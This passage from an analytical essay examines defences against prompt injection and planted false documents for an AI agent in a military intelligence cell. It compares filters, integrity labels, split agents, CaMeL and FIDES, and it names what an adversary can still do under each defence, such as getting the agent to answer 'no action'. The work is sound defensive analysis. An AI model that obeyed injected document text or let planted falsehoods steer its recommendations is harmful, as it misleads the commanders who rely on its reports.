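If the commander sees the roadside camera's images directly, the adversary also has to hide real vehicles, for instance by moving them at night or under covers. Military deception has always involved such measures, but they take more resources than writing text and put people and equipment where someone may notice them.

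Corroboration increases false alarms if the cell stands down only when both sources are clear, because either one can keep it on alert. If two independent sources each raise a false alarm on 5% of quiet mornings, the cell will face at least one on 9.75% of them. If the cell tires of these alarms, it may start requiring both sources to agree before it acts, and an adversary then needs to fool only one source to keep it from acting.

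### The measures in the example enclave

The table applies each measure on its own to the morning of the convoy.

| Measure | Obeyed instructions | Believed falsehoods | Shifted emphasis | What the adversary can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in front of the diode | Stops hidden text and familiar wording | No effect | Removes duplicate articles | Publish two plainly worded false reports |
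| Integrity labels on tool requests | Can't cause a consequential request | Can't cause one | Can't cause one | Change the report and the recommendation |
| Steps fixed in advance | Can't add a tool request | No effect | No effect | Supply a false place for a planned flight |
| Narrow tools and argument checks | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Have the drone sent to an approved but wrong area |
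| Three permitted answers | Can't pass instructions on to the next reader | No effect | Leaves no page to slant, but can still tip the answer | Obtain "no action" |
| Roadside camera, seen directly by the commander | Can expose the result | Can expose the result | Can expose the result | Hide the vehicles from the camera as well |

The cell can protect its two tools quite well by splitting the work between two agents. One reads the press and has no tools. The other can request the tools but reads only the commander's orders and the cell's own data, so no article can directly make it block an address. The separation fails if the second agent also reads the first one's report, because the article's claims then reach it in the cell's own format.

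The threat report is harder to protect because its purpose is to pass the documents' contents to the commander. Filters, fixed steps and tool limits all leave the false closure in the report. Only the camera and a knowledgeable endorser provide evidence that the adversary didn't write.

### What protection costs in usefulness

An output wholly immune to a document can't use that document. This follows from the integrity version of noninterference, and an experiment by Choi and colleagues illustrates it. Only the strict mode of CaMeL stopped every forgery. CaMeL is a system that plans the agent's work before reading outside data and tracks where each value came from. Choi and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the agent's final answer as well as its tool requests. With this defence, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

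Whether the cell should accept some influence in exchange for better warnings depends on how often the adversary interferes. Suppose the cell's own sensors would raise the alarm on 60% of mornings with a threat, and an agent that also reads the press would do so on 90%. If the adversary changes the agent's answer to "no action" on a share *q* of those mornings, the agent gives warning on 0.9(1 − *q*) of them, which is better than the sensors alone only while *q* is below one-third.

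The cell can produce two assessments, one from its own data alone and one from that data plus the documents, show the commander both, and treat a warning in either as a warning. If the adversary interferes on half of the mornings with a threat, the agent that reads everything warns on only 45% of them. With both assessments, the commander gets a warning on 75% of them (60% of those with interference and 90% of the rest). However often the adversary interferes, this figure can't fall below 60%, because false documents can't affect the assessment made from the cell's own data. The adversary can still use them to cause false alarms.

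The usual response to the trade-off is to keep influence away from consequential actions rather than eliminate it. FIDES takes this approach, which works well for many agents. An office assistant can read hostile email without much harm if the email can't cause a payment or a leak. The user may get a bad summary but can check it against the messages.

In the enclave, the reply holds for blocking an address, which the cell can base entirely on its own data. It is weaker for the recommendation, because recommending "no action" has consequences even if the agent requests no tool. Costa and colleagues note that the software can also check responses to the user against the policy when those responses matter. But a strict check would reject every report that draws on the press.

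The cell can instead apply the principle to the commander's decisions. A standing order could forbid moving the drone off the road because of outside documents alone. The article about the closure could still prompt someone to call the roads authority, and it could still appear in the report with its source, but it could not end the watch by itself. The drone would waste a flight on mornings when the road is closed but nobody has been able to confirm it.
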